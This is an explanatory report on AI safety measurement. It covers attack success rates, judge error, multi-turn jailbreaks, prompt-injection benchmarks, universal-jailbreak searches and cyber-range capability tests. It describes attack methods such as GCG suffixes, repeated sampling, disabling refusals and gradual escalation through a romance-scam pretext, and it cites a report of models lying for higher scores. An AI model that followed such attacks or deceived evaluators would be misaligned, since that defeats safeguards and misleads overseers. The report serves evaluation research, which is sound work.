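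To estimate the average, ProEval picks the question whose answer would most reduce the uncertainty about S. It then averages its predictions over all the questions, including those it never asked, so the estimate does not depend on the chosen questions being typical. To find failures, it picks questions that may well exceed the threshold, favoring those whose predictions are least certain. It can also prompt a language model with likely failures to generate harder examples.

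ProEval estimated failure rates well when it had other models' scores on the same benchmark to learn from. Huang and colleagues tested Gemini 2.5 Flash on 1% of the questions in each of nine benchmarks. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, ProEval's estimate was 1.3 percentage points from the true failure rate, compared with 4.0 points for a random sample of the same size. On DICES, which concerns the safety of chatbot conversations, ProEval's error was 6.7 points and the random sample's was 10.0. On the benchmarks for which they report sample sizes, ProEval came within one point of the true rate with 8 to 65 times fewer questions than the methods they compared it with.

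The search used GSM8K and StrategyQA, a set of questions that need several steps of reasoning. Gemini 2.5 Flash was again the model tested, and Gemini 3 Pro wrote the new questions. The results below are for the simplest version of ProEval, which measures similarity from the text alone. A higher diversity score means more varied questions.

| Source of the questions | Failures, StrategyQA | Failures, GSM8K | Diversity, StrategyQA / GSM8K |
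|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice from the existing pool | 17.3% | 7.0% | 0.59 / 0.59 |
| ProEval's choice from the same pool | 48.0% | 30.0% | 0.54 / 0.55 |
| New questions, no guidance | 30.3% | 7.3% | 0.64 / 0.69 |
| New questions modelled on likely failures | 40.3% | 27.7% | 0.71 / 0.73 |
| The same, moved to a new topic | 26.0% | 31.3% | 0.74 / 0.73 |

The first two rows cover the same model and question pool. Gemini 2.5 Flash failed 7% of the mathematics problems chosen at random and 30% of those ProEval chose, so treating ProEval's selection as a representative sample would overstate the failure rate more than fourfold.

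The table also shows that ProEval's choices from the pool were less varied than random ones. Huang and colleagues note that a language model shown problems about counting apples tends to write more of the same. They therefore picked a topic separately and told the model to carry the difficulty over to it. This worked well in mathematics, but on StrategyQA this method found fewer failures than unguided writing did, so the overall claim of two to five times as many failures does not hold for every comparison.

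ProEval's value for safety testing is still uncertain. Huang and colleagues searched for failures only on reasoning and mathematics, where an answer is right or wrong. Their safety benchmarks measured whether a model's judgement of some content matched human labels, which reveals little about how the model itself behaves under attack. The method also depends on earlier results for a benchmark, which a test made from a new red-team finding does not have. Without such results, its simplest version beat random sampling on six of the nine sets, and on DICES it missed the true rate by 26 points.

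### What conversion loses

Rerunning a test can catch a known failure that has returned, but it will rarely reveal a new kind of failure, such as GPT-4o's imitation of its users' voices. A company's tests also reflect what its staff worry about. Anthropic has acknowledged that companies do much of their alignment testing internally and publish the results late or not at all, which allows blind spots to develop. Partly for this reason, it held a joint exercise with OpenAI in June and July 2025, in which each company ran some of its tests on the other's models.

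Converting a finding into a test also tends to shorten it, because a single message is much easier to copy, vary and grade than a long conversation. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) makes this one of its main criticisms of current practice. Ryan, in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*, quotes the company's warning that people extract harmful information by gradual escalation, so a model that handles the first message well may go wrong by the fifth.

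Business Standard describes one of Anthropic's examples, in which a user presents a romance scam as an effort to help a recently widowed relative find a wealthy partner. Each question looks harmless, and only the whole conversation reveals the purpose. Anthropic recommends having one model play the user and respond to the tested model's replies, so the conversation can develop differently each time. The tested model fails the whole conversation if any reply is inappropriate.

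Cisco, which sells security products for AI, compared 15 models using about 30,000 single prompts and nearly 7,000 attacks spread over more than 1,400 conversations, according to Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds* (2026). The models ranked differently on the two kinds of test. The attack success rate for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 rose from a few per cent on single prompts to nearly 25% in conversation, and for Google's Gemini 3 Pro from about 18% to 73%. For Anthropic's Claude models, it rose from a few per cent to between 11% and 16%.

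Gradual persuasion is only one possible reason for these increases. A conversation also gives the attacker more chances. If each attempt had an independent 18% chance of success, five attempts would have a 63% chance of at least one success. Amazon's three Nova models resisted attacks better in conversation than on single prompts, which suggests that the two tests also used different attacks. Cisco's figures are good evidence that a single-prompt score poorly predicts resistance in conversation, but they don't isolate the effect of length.

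*CompanionSafe* (2026), a test of AI companions, is better suited to that question. It generates the same 1,300 dialogues at lengths of one, three, five and seven turns, with a simulated user instructed to target a particular weakness. Longer conversations do not always make a model worse. In *Evaluating safeguarding in multi-turn conversations with AI assistants*, models became more likely to acknowledge a risk of suicide after the user had disclosed it several times, although 14% of their responses encouraged the user to keep talking to the model.

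A grading rule that counts only refusals also ignores context. Anthropic points out that a model that refuses every question about suicide would get an excellent refusal score while failing people who need sympathy and directions to human help. In biology and computer security, most questions have legitimate uses, and a good answer often helps while withholding operational details. Anthropic therefore recommends measuring harmful compliance and needless refusal together. This makes grading harder, because the judge must assess the quality of an answer instead of just checking for a refusal.

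Results also depend on how the product is set up. Cisco found that turning on the reasoning mode of xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast cut the success rate of attacks in conversation from 88% to roughly half that. None of the public benchmarks or model documentation Cisco reviewed showed this difference. Prompts sent straight to the model also bypass the company's monitoring and enforcement.

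## What an attack success rate measures

Cisco's percentages are attack success rates. To calculate one, testers put n harmful requests to the model, usually in disguise or with text added to get past the safeguards, and a judge rules on each answer. If Pᵢ is a request, Rᵢ is the model's answer to it and J is the judge's verdict (1 for a success, 0 for a failure), the rate is

ASR = (1/n) Σ J(Rᵢ, Pᵢ)

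A model that gives in on 26 of 520 requests therefore has a rate of 5%.

An attack success rate depends on which requests the testers choose, how they attack, how they set up the model and how they judge its responses. It also depends on how they count repeated tries at the same request. Many testers record a success if any of the tries worked. Chouldechova and colleagues therefore call the term misleading, because it suggests the share of attacks that succeed, when the figure is usually the share of requests on which the attacker eventually succeeded. Testers who count this way can raise the rate by trying each request more times.

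### When two rates can be compared

Chouldechova and colleagues at Microsoft ask when a difference between two attack success rates is evidence that one model is safer than another, or that one attack works better. They draw a parallel with medicine. If 65% of patients survive three years on a new treatment and 40% on the old one, doctors use those percentages to estimate how future patients would fare on each. Doctors would not compare two-year survival on the new treatment with three-year survival on the old one, however many patients took part.

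An attack success rate is also an estimate of the probability that a certain kind of attacker succeeds on a request drawn from a certain range of requests. Chouldechova and colleagues argue that two rates can be meaningfully compared if they meet two conditions. The first, conceptual coherence, is that it makes sense to compare the underlying probabilities. The second, measurement validity, is that each rate accurately measures its own probability. This requires requests that represent the harm in question and a judge whose verdicts match the intended definition of success. Testing more requests reduces random error but does not fix a comparison that fails either condition.

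Their main example of an incoherent comparison comes from a 2023 paper by Yangsibo Huang and co-authors, who attacked Llama 2 13B Chat, an open model from Meta. The paper reports a success rate of 89% for its own method, which varies the settings that control how randomly a model picks its words, and 31% for GCG, a rival method that searches for a string of characters to add to the request. But the new method produced 392 answers to each request (eight under each of 49 settings), and a scoring model picked the most promising one for the judge, while GCG produced only one answer. A request that succeeds 1% of the time has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 tries, so the comparison is weak evidence of which attack is better.

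Comparisons between types of harm have a similar problem. If a model has a higher rate for adult content than for crime, the adult-content requests may just have been easier to get answered. The comparison would make sense if both sets of requests came from real use, because the rates would then measure how often each problem occurs in practice.

The requests testers write can undermine the validity of an attack success rate. If complying with them would not clearly break the usage policy, a high rate is weak evidence of danger. Junjie Chu and co-authors wrote 160 requests that were supposed to break AI companies' usage policies, including one for tips on using adult dating apps. Some models complied with between 31% and 52% of the requests when asked plainly, with no attack. Chu's team also reported attack success rates above 80% on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 for political activities, which OpenAI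 had banned. Chouldechova and colleagues judged that complying with the ten political requests would clearly break the policy in one case, might break it in seven, and would not in the other two.

### What repeated attempts do to a rate

Chouldechova and colleagues also reran the 2023 experiment to separate the effect of the settings from the effect of trying many times. They used the same 100 requests and collected 49 answers to each one under every setting. On Llama 2 13B Chat, the chance that a single answer succeeded stayed at about 20%, except at the most random settings. But the share of requests with at least one success in 49 answers rose as the settings became more random. Greater randomness made many requests less likely to succeed on any one try, but it gave a small chance of success to more of the requests that previously had almost none. These changes nearly cancelled out in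 the average, but 49 tries were often enough for a request with a small chance to succeed at least once.

In another test, they put Chu's 160 requests to Llama 2 7B Chat 50 times each at a very random setting, without any jailbreak. At least one answer succeeded for 83% of the requests. In Chu's study, which also allowed about 50 tries, the best of 17 jailbreak methods reached 88% on that model, and most stayed below 60%. The two studies used different judges, so the gap between 83% and 88% may not reflect a real difference. Still, anyone who claims a better jailbreak should first show that it succeeds more often than repeating the request without one.

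The arithmetic behind these results is short. If each attempt at a request has an independent chance p of success, then K attempts produce at least one success with probability 1 − (1 − p)ᴷ. With a 1% chance on every request, 200 attempts succeed on about 87% of requests. But an average of 1% can also hide large differences between requests:

| Chance of success per attempt | Rate after 1 attempt | After 10 | After 200 |
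|---|---|---|---|
| 1% on every request | 1% | 9.6% | 87% |
| 2% on half the requests, zero on the rest | 1% | 9.1% | 49% |
| Certain on one request in a hundred, zero on the rest | 1% | 1% | 1% |

Equal chances always give the highest figure, so a single-attempt rate of 1% could mean a success rate anywhere from 1% to 87% after 200 attempts. The first two rows hardly differ after ten attempts, so a short test would not distinguish them either. Testers have to make the repeated attempts to learn what a persistent attacker could achieve.

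Published results for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, a model from late 2025, show how the success rate rises with the number of attempts. The test used prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that a model processes, such as a web page. According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, strong attacks from a benchmark by the security company Gray Swan succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with a hundred. If every case had been equally vulnerable, the rate would have risen to about 38% after ten attempts and 99% after a hundred. The lower rate observed after a hundred attempts suggests that some cases were much harder to attack than others, although similarity between the repeated attacks could have had the same effect.

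Whether 4.7% or 63% is the better measure of danger depends on the threat model. An attacker who plants instructions on a popular web page may get one attempt at each of thousands of AI agents, so the single-attempt rate gives a fair estimate of how many will follow the instructions. Someone who wants a chatbot's help with a weapon needs only one attempt to succeed and can keep trying until the company closes the account, so the relevant rate is the one for as many attempts as the company's monitoring would allow.

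### When no attack succeeds

The upper limit of 0.57% for 520 clean prompts came from setting (1 − p)ⁿ equal to 0.05, and there is a simple approximation for it. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the upper limit is about 3/n. After 300 random trials without a success, a true rate of 1% is still just about credible. If that rate applied equally to every request, an attacker with 200 attempts at each would succeed on most requests.

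The rule of 3/n holds only for independent trials drawn at random from the population the tester wants to describe, so it gives no limit on the success rate of attacks that experts picked by hand.

*FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026) describes a test of four models by FAR.AI, a non-profit that researches AI security. FAR.AI collected more than 60 publicly documented jailbreak techniques, then ran 1,000 random combinations and 500 expert-guided combinations of them against each model. An attack counted as a "universal jailbreak" if it succeeded on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a field such as biology. FAR.AI found 448 universal jailbreaks for xAI's Grok 4.5 and 249 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, but none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol.

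For the two models that withstood every attack, the 1,000 random trials put an upper limit of about 0.3% on the attack success rate. That limit applies only to combinations of those published techniques, not to new ones. The 500 expert-guided trials were probably a harder test, and withstanding them is impressive, but the result can't be converted into a failure rate or an upper limit on one. On Grok 4.5, random search produced 63 universal jailbreaks and the experts' attacks produced 385. If each attack counts once, that is about 6% of the random attacks and 77% of the guided ones.

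FAR.AI also put the cost of finding a universal jailbreak at about $58 for Grok 4.5 and more than $14,200 for the models where it found none. A search that finds nothing does not support a lower limit that high. If the attacks were random draws, spending $14,200 would produce no success about 37% of the time when the true average cost was $14,200, and about 5% of the time when it was $4,700. By the same standard as the 3/n rule, the lower limit is therefore about $4,700, a third of the money spent. That is still about eighty times the cost for Grok 4.5, so the conclusion that the models differ greatly holds.

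### When the judge is wrong

Judges make two kinds of mistake, and statisticians describe them with two numbers. Sensitivity is the share of real successes that the judge recognises. Specificity is the share of real failures that the judge correctly rejects. The rate that testers observe combines real successes with false alarms:

observed rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

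Solving for the true rate gives the standard correction:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose a judge with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95% labels 10% of attacks successful. The corrected rate is 0.05/0.85, or about 5.9%, so nearly half of the reported successes were false alarms. The same judge would label 5% of attacks successful even for a model that resisted every attack. For models with strong safeguards, the judge's false alarms can easily outnumber the real failures, and a reported rate of 2% or 3% means little unless the judge's specificity is very high.

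A judge's mistakes would matter less if they were the same for every model. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which two models each have a true attack success rate of 50% and the judge is right about 80% of the answers from each. The observed rates are still 46% and 60%, because the judge misses more real successes from one model and raises more false alarms on the other. Maksym Andriushchenko and co-authors noticed a similar problem with real models. Their judges often misread one of Claude 2.1's safe ways of responding as harmful, which rarely happened with other models. In the same work, a rule-based judge put the rate at 24% for Claude Haiku and 40% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while a judge based on ChatGPT gave 64% and 36%, which made Sonnet look safer than Haiku.

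The attack can also affect the judge's accuracy. Adding strings of meaningless characters to a request may make the model produce nonsense, which some widely used judges misclassify as compliance. Such an attack could get a high score because of these errors.

### Eight judges on the same answers

In *What Counts as Attack Success?* (November 2026), Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues reviewed 76 papers on red teaming, 66 of which reported attack success rates, to examine how researchers decide what counts as harmful. Only five papers developed their own definition of harm, and 23 gave none. Most of the rest used a definition from earlier work or left the decision to the model they used as a judge.

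They then tested how much the choice of judge matters. They put all 520 AdvBench requests to two older Meta models, Llama-2-7B-chat and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, using two attacks. One was GCG, and the other disabled a model's internal tendency to refuse, which requires access to the model itself. Eight automated judges rated each of the 2,080 answers. One judge searched for phrases typical of refusals, three were ready-made classifiers, and four were GPT-4o with different instructions taken from published papers. Ruyuan Wan, the first author, also labelled the 1,040 answers to the GCG attack by hand, following written guidelines.

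By her labels, GCG succeeded 22 times on Llama-2 (4.2%) and 26 times on Llama-3 (5.0%), a difference that chance could easily explain. The automated judges gave rates from 1.9% to 7.7%. Their mistakes, measured against her labels, also went in different directions:

| Judge | Successes it missed, out of 48 | Failures it counted as successes, out of 992 |
|---|---|---|
| Search for refusal phrases | 7 | 27 |
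| Llama Guard 3 (Meta) | 3 | 20 |
| HarmBench classifier | 21 | 6 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 35 | 45 |

Two of the eight judges ranked the models' safety in opposite orders. The HarmBench classifier gave Llama-2 a higher attack success rate than Llama-3 (4.4% against 1.9%), while OpenAI Moderation gave it a lower one (3.5% against 7.7%). Only the second difference was statistically significant after Wan and colleagues allowed for the number of comparisons. The HarmBench classifier missed 16 of Llama-3's 26 successes, nearly all of them answers to requests for misinformation such as fake news or fake reviews. OpenAI Moderation wrongly flagged 34 of Llama-3's answers, of which 32 were refusals, mostly of requests about bombs or weapons. It processes the answer without the request, and the mention of a bomb apparently triggered it.

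These counts show why the correction for judge error needs separate error rates for each model. The HarmBench classifier detected 17 of the 22 successes on Llama-2 but only 10 of the 26 on Llama-3. A researcher who pooled the two models would estimate a sensitivity of 56% and a specificity of 99.4%, and would correct the success rates to 6.9% for Llama-2 and 2.4% for Llama-3, widening the gap between two models that hardly differed. With separate error rates, the corrected figures are 4.2% and 5.0%, which match the hand-labelled rates because the error rates come from the same labels. In practice, a researcher would label a sample of answers from each model and apply the correction to the rest.

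The same judge can give different attack success rates depending on which scores researchers count as successes. One GPT-4o judge rated answers from 1 to 5. The rate was 4.6% when every score of 3 or more counted as a success, and 1.3% when only a 5 did. Another judge, which scored answers from 0 to 10, gave nearly the same rate whatever the cutoff, because almost all its scores were near 0 or 10.

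Some of the disagreement was about what harm means, which no correction can settle. Wan and colleagues describe a model that was asked for fake news and wrote an obviously joking headline about a pizza-powered Tesla, adding that it was false. The model roughly complied, but the result could hardly hurt anyone. A search for refusal phrases counts this as a successful attack, while a person might not. Wan and colleagues' own guidelines counted instructions for a weapon as a success even if they would not work, but counted fake news only if it could plausibly do harm.

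The attack that disables refusals had a far higher success rate than GCG under all eight judges, although the gap ranged from 58 to 91 percentage points. The choice of judge therefore matters most for differences of a few points, which often separate the leading models in a public ranking. The study is limited because one person supplied the hand labels, all the requests were in English, and both models are old and small. Its percentages do not apply to current models. Wan and colleagues recommend that researchers state what they count as harm, check the judge against a small set of human labels, report the judge's version and cutoff, and repeat important comparisons with a second judge.

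### Reading the published figures

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, published in December 2026, covers 78 current models and 17 benchmarks, though not every model has a result on every benchmark. For the benchmarks on chemical and biological weapons, Gray Swan reports the chance of getting past the safeguards in one attempt. For prompt injection, it reports the chance that at least one of 15 attacks succeeds, according to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*. For its public contests, in which people attack models for prizes, Gray Swan reports successes per message sent.

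| Test | What the percentage counts | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Biological misuse | Success within one attempt | GPT-6.2 Astra 2.9%; Gemini 4 Neon 6.2% |
| Prompt injection | Success within 15 attacks | Gemini 4 Argon 2.3%; Nemotron 3.5 Super VL 94.3% |
| Public contest, November 2026 | Successes per message | GPT-6.1 Terra 0.3%; Nemotron 3.5 Super VL 11.4% |

GPT-6.2 Astra's 2.9% and Gemini 4 Argon's 2.3% measure different things, because the first is a success rate for one attempt and the second is a rate within 15 attacks. The attackers also had different aims. If all the prompt-injection cases were equally vulnerable, 2.3% within 15 attacks would mean about 0.16% per attack. A rate of 2.9% for one attempt could become anything from 2.9% to 36% within 15. The figures of 94.3% and 11.4% for Nvidia's Nemotron do not conflict either, since 94.3% within 15 attacks is about 17% per attack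 if all cases are equally vulnerable.

Readers can easily lose sight of the number of attempts. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores*, another news report on the tracker, gives the 2.3% for Gemini 4 Argon as an attack success rate without mentioning the 15 attacks.

The contest figures depend just as much on the unit counted. In a November 2026 contest, 4,508 people sent 5.7 million messages and got past a model's safeguards 157,308 times, or in 2.8% of messages. Only 1,179 of the participants, about 26%, succeeded at all. Someone who succeeds on the tenth message adds ten attempts and one success, a rate of 10%, but counting whole conversations would give 100%. Gray Swan (2025) reported 62,000 successes in 1.8 million attempts, about 3.4%, for an earlier contest that it ran with UK AISI. Zou's *Current State of AI Agent Security* reports what appear to be the same results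 both as one violation in every 25 chats and as an attack success rate of 100%, which presumably means that at least one attack succeeded against every target. All of these figures may be correct, but a reader would get a very different impression from 100% than from 3.4%.

A rate also depends on where the attacks came from. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of NIST, analysed attacks from a contest it had worked on with Gray Swan. Attacks that people had developed against the more robust models often worked on weaker models too, but the reverse was not true. A fixed set of attacks developed mostly against weaker models would therefore make a robust model look safer than it is. Gray Swan draws the attacks for its tests from the contests and keeps the benchmark questions private so that developers cannot train on them, but this also prevents outsiders from checking whether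 the requests are harmful.

The developer's own figures for Claude Opus 4.5 covered one, ten and a hundred attempts, while the tracker's covered fifteen. SecureBio's refusal rate in the GPT-6 Astra system card doesn't show how many of the refused requests would still be refused on a second or tenth try. A developer that cites such a rate when deciding whether to release a model should at least say how many attempts it covers. MLCommons' *Announcing a New Standard for AI Security Measurement* describes a narrower but safer comparison, in which testers score one system with and without attacks, using the same criteria both times. Even this comparison could mislead if the attack changed how often the judge made mistakes.

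### Who pays for the testing

Gray Swan has a commercial interest in the subject. It raised $40 million in May 2026 and has more than 20 customers, according to *Gray Swan, The AI Security Company Trusted by Every Major Frontier Lab* (Link, 2026). It names Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta as users of its platform, and 11 recent system cards cite its work. It sells a monitoring product that blocks dangerous behaviour and another that attacks models automatically, and trains both on attacks from its contests. On its sales page, *The Evaluation Frontier Labs Trust Before They Ship*, Gray Swan also offers developers private tests before release, including comparisons with competing models.

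iAfrica reports that Gray Swan says it pays for its public evaluations itself and controls what it publishes. It is not completely separate from AI companies, however, because they contributed to the $300,000 in prizes for a contest that Gray Swan's *Latest News* announced in October 2026, and Gray Swan developed 12 of the tracker's 17 benchmarks with Nvidia. Nvidia's own model still had the worst result on prompt injection. The models of OpenAI and Anthropic, which are Gray Swan customers, did well on several tests, but they were also the two that withstood FAR.AI's attacks, which makes favouritism a less likely explanation.

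A company that sells protection benefits when unprotected models look vulnerable. It can make them look that way without falsifying anything, by reporting the success rate within fifteen attacks instead of one. Developers have the opposite incentive, since a single-attempt rate makes their models look safer. Publishing the rate at several attempt counts, as in the Opus 4.5 results, makes selective reporting harder for both.

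## How a quantitative capability evaluation is built, and where it fails

An attack success rate measures how well a model's safeguards resist attack. To measure what the model could do without them, evaluators need tasks it can succeed or fail at, and some reason to think that its success would help someone planning harm. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) describes how the AI developers in this industry body try to connect task results to real-world harm.

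### From a threat to a score

Suppose a developer wants to know whether its model would help someone with only basic technical training make a biological weapon. The evaluators write this down as a threat model, then ask specialists which steps stop such a person today. The Forum calls these steps bottlenecks and gives practical laboratory skill as an example. If the model doesn't help with a bottleneck, its help with easier steps shouldn't be enough to cause the harm, so the test can focus on the bottlenecks.

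The evaluators then look for harmless tasks that need the same skill as a bottleneck. For example, a person with little laboratory experience is likely to get stuck when an experiment fails and the written instructions don't explain why, so evaluators could use questions about failed experiments as a stand-in. The Virology Capabilities Test, on which GPT-6 Astra outscored SecureBio's experts, is a set of such questions.

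The designers also need a scoring rule. If each question has four options and one right answer, a model that guesses will get about 25%. If the model must mark all the true statements in a list of five and none of the false ones, a guess is right about one time in 32, so even a low score reflects some knowledge.

A score is hard to interpret without a human baseline. Astra scored about 56%, more than twice the experts' average, which suggests that the model could often stand in for an expert adviser. Measuring how much an untrained person would gain from its advice requires a trial with people.

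Finally, the evaluators work out how far chance could have moved the score. If the questions are a random sample of those they might have asked, the 95% margin of error for a share p measured on n questions is roughly

margin = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

A score of 56% on 300 questions has a margin of error of plus or minus 5.6 percentage points. This is precise enough to distinguish the model from experts who average 22%, but not from another model that scores 53%. Evaluators can compare two models more precisely by comparing their answers to each question, since both were given the same mix of easy and hard questions.

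Developers don't build a new test for every model. According to the Forum, they may first check whether a model does worse on standard benchmarks than an older one they already consider safe. If it doesn't, they test the bottlenecks. If no bottleneck seems to remain, they can simulate a large part of the threat, for example by having novices attempt a harmless version of the whole sequence with and without the model. A simulation costs much more, but its result doesn't depend on whether the specialists picked the right bottleneck.

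### Answering questions and carrying out tasks

Question sets are easy to run and can be large enough to give a fairly precise score. However, they test what a model knows, not whether it can apply that knowledge. Someone who can name the fault in an experiment may still be unable to perform it, or to plan the ten experiments that should follow. A percentage score also doesn't correspond to any natural unit of ability. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y* argues that benchmark scores can show which of two models is better but not by how much, because a small rise in the score might reflect a large gain in ability or hardly any.

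In an agent task, the model gets tools, such as a command line, and works through many steps until it finishes or reaches a set limit. A program then checks the result. In many computer-security tasks, the model must break into a practice system and retrieve a hidden piece of text called a flag, which is hard to fake.

UK AISI has 96 such tasks. Its paper *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* sorts 70 of them by the experience a person would need: 18 suit a technical person with little security knowledge, 25 need roughly one to three years' experience, 19 need three to ten, and eight need more than ten. No model could complete the expert tasks before April 2025. A year later, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded on them 73% of the time.

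Even with automatic checking, evaluators must choose how to score partial success. ExploitBench, a public benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University, has 41 tasks based on real flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs web programs, and awards credit for each stage on the way to a working attack. In July 2026, UK AISI and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) used it to test Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports a score of 32%, but the model did not reach the most serious stage, running code of its choice on the target, in any task. The most capable models reached it in 20 tasks on average. For someone who needs a complete attack, Kimi K3's failure to reach that stage matters more than its overall score.

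Because a model may succeed at a task once and fail the next time, evaluators run each task more than once. METR, a non-profit that tests what AI models can do on their own, runs every task six times. But repeating tasks improves the estimate less than adding new ones. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If a test has 30 tasks of this kind and the model succeeds half the time on the mixed ones, running each task once gives a margin of error of about 18 percentage points. Running each task six times, for 180 runs in all, reduces it only to 15, because repeating a task doesn't show how the model would do on a different one. Running 120 different tasks once each would reduce it to 9.

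Agent tasks leave out anything a program cannot check and most of the context of a real job. Each task is self-contained, with a clear goal and a known solution. A model that solves hacking tasks of this kind may still be unable to choose a real target, break in and leave undetected.

### The 32-step network range

UK AISI builds simulated networks called cyber ranges to test whether models can link many attack steps. UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes one called The Last Ones, which imitates a company network of about 20 machines in four sections. The attack has 32 steps, which UK AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* shows nine milestones, from first reconnaissance to control of the whole network. The evaluators give the model access to the network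 and tell it to attack. In each attempt, the model can use up to 100 million tokens, the fragments of text that a language model reads and writes.

These are the published results at that limit:

| Model | Complete attacks | Average steps reached |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 0 of 10 | 16 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, first version tested (April 2026) | 3 of 10 | 22 |
| GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | – |
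| Claude Mythos Preview, later version | 6 of 10 | – |
| Kimi K3 (July 2026) | 1 of 10 | 17 |
| Most capable US models in the Kimi K3 assessment | 6 and 7 of 10 | 28.5 |

Ten attempts give only a rough estimate of a model's success rate. With no success in ten, the true rate could be as high as 26%, by the same calculation as for a clean run of harmful prompts, so Opus 4.6 might have completed the attack if UK AISI had kept trying. If the two versions of Mythos Preview were equally able, chance would produce a gap at least as wide as three successes against six more than a third of the time. But the later version also completed a second range, Cooling Tower, which no model had completed before, in three of ten attempts, so the improvement was probably real. The gap between Kimi K3's one success and the best model's seven is harder to explain by chance, because two equally able models would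 differ by that much only about 2% of the time.

TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* describes the steps as checkpoints in a largely sequential path, which helps explain how quickly the results changed. If a model had the same independent chance q of success at every step, its chance of completing the attack would be q³². Raising q from 96.3% to 98.4% would double that chance from 30% to 60%. Real steps differ in difficulty and a model can retry them, so the calculation is only a guide.

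A sequential test also can't measure the skills needed after the point where a model gets stuck. Cooling Tower simulates an attack on industrial equipment, but the first version of Mythos Preview failed in the ordinary office network that comes before that equipment. UK AISI therefore drew no conclusion about the model's skill with industrial systems. It also could not tell why GLM-5.2, a Chinese model, stalled around step 11 of The Last Ones. The model may have lacked the skill for that step or been unable to keep a long plan going.

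The range is easier than a real target because it has no defenders or defensive software, a model is not penalized for setting off alarms, and the designers made sure that a route to full control exists. UK AISI therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview can attack small, weakly defended networks once someone has given it access. The range is also smaller in scale than a real offensive operation, which Irregular's *Introducing SOLVE+* estimates takes weeks or months of expert effort.

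### Turning success into hours

The number of steps a model completes on a cyber range can't be compared with its percentage score on a question set. METR addresses this by measuring every task by how long it takes people. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks (2025)* introduced the 50% time horizon, which is how long skilled people take on tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate.

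METR first works out how long each task takes a human. For most tasks, it pays professionals in software, machine learning or computer security, with about five years' experience on average, to do the task as fast as they can, then takes the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times. For the rest, it uses estimates or times from its own quality checks.

It then fits a curve to each model's results. If P is the chance of success on a task that takes people a time t, the curve is

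ln(P / (1 − P)) = b × (ln h − ln t)

The left side is the logarithm of the odds of success, so each doubling of the task's length lowers the odds by the same factor. The number b controls how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the right side is zero, the odds are even and P is 50%, which makes h the 50% time horizon. At 80% success the odds are four to one. Putting ln 4 on the left and solving for t gives

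80% horizon = h / 4^(1/b)

The two horizons can be far apart. In late 2025, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.5's 50% horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes and its 80% horizon at 27 minutes, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. These figures are now out of date because they come from an older set of tasks. The ratio of 289 minutes to 27 is 10.7, which makes b about 0.585, so each doubling of task length cuts the odds of success by a third. The same curve predicts 90% success on tasks of about seven minutes and 20% success on tasks of about 52 hours.

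Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of nearly five hours, the longest METR had published, but its 80% horizon was only about half an hour, roughly level with older models. A newspaper could have reported either figure. With a steeper curve (b = 1), the same 50% horizon would have gone with an 80% horizon of 72 minutes. The 80% horizon is more relevant to someone deciding whether to let the model work unsupervised. The 50% horizon may understate the threat from an attacker who can retry easily and recognise success.

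The horizon measures the difficulty of a task, so it doesn't show how long a model works. A model that succeeds usually takes much less time than a person. The people METR times don't know the project, so METR compares its two-hour tasks to two hours' work by a new employee or a freelancer. A colleague who knew the project would often be faster.

### How firm the horizons are

Forecasters rely heavily on these numbers. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* reports that the AI Futures Project, which published the scenario *AI 2027*, called METR's benchmark the best available for extrapolating to very capable AI.

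The choice of tasks can change a model's estimated time horizon considerably. In January 2026, METR expanded its set from 170 tasks to 228, and the number that take people at least eight hours rose from 14 to 31. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) compares estimates for the same models before and after the change. Opus 4.5's horizon rose by 11% and GPT-5's by 55%, while those of two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%. In March, METR also corrected a mistake in how it fitted the curves, which lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%, according to its *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026).

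METR's estimates of how long tasks take people are also uncertain. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a post on the forum LessWrong, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed the data. METR's averages leave out people who tried a task and failed, although they would presumably have needed longer than those who succeeded. Accounting for them raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. If the people METR timed were systematically faster or slower than typical experts, by as much as such people usually differ from one another, every horizon would be wrong by a factor of 2.3. An error that multiplies all the horizons by the same factor does not change their growth rate, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR had used more skilled people for its harder tasks, which would affect the growth rate.

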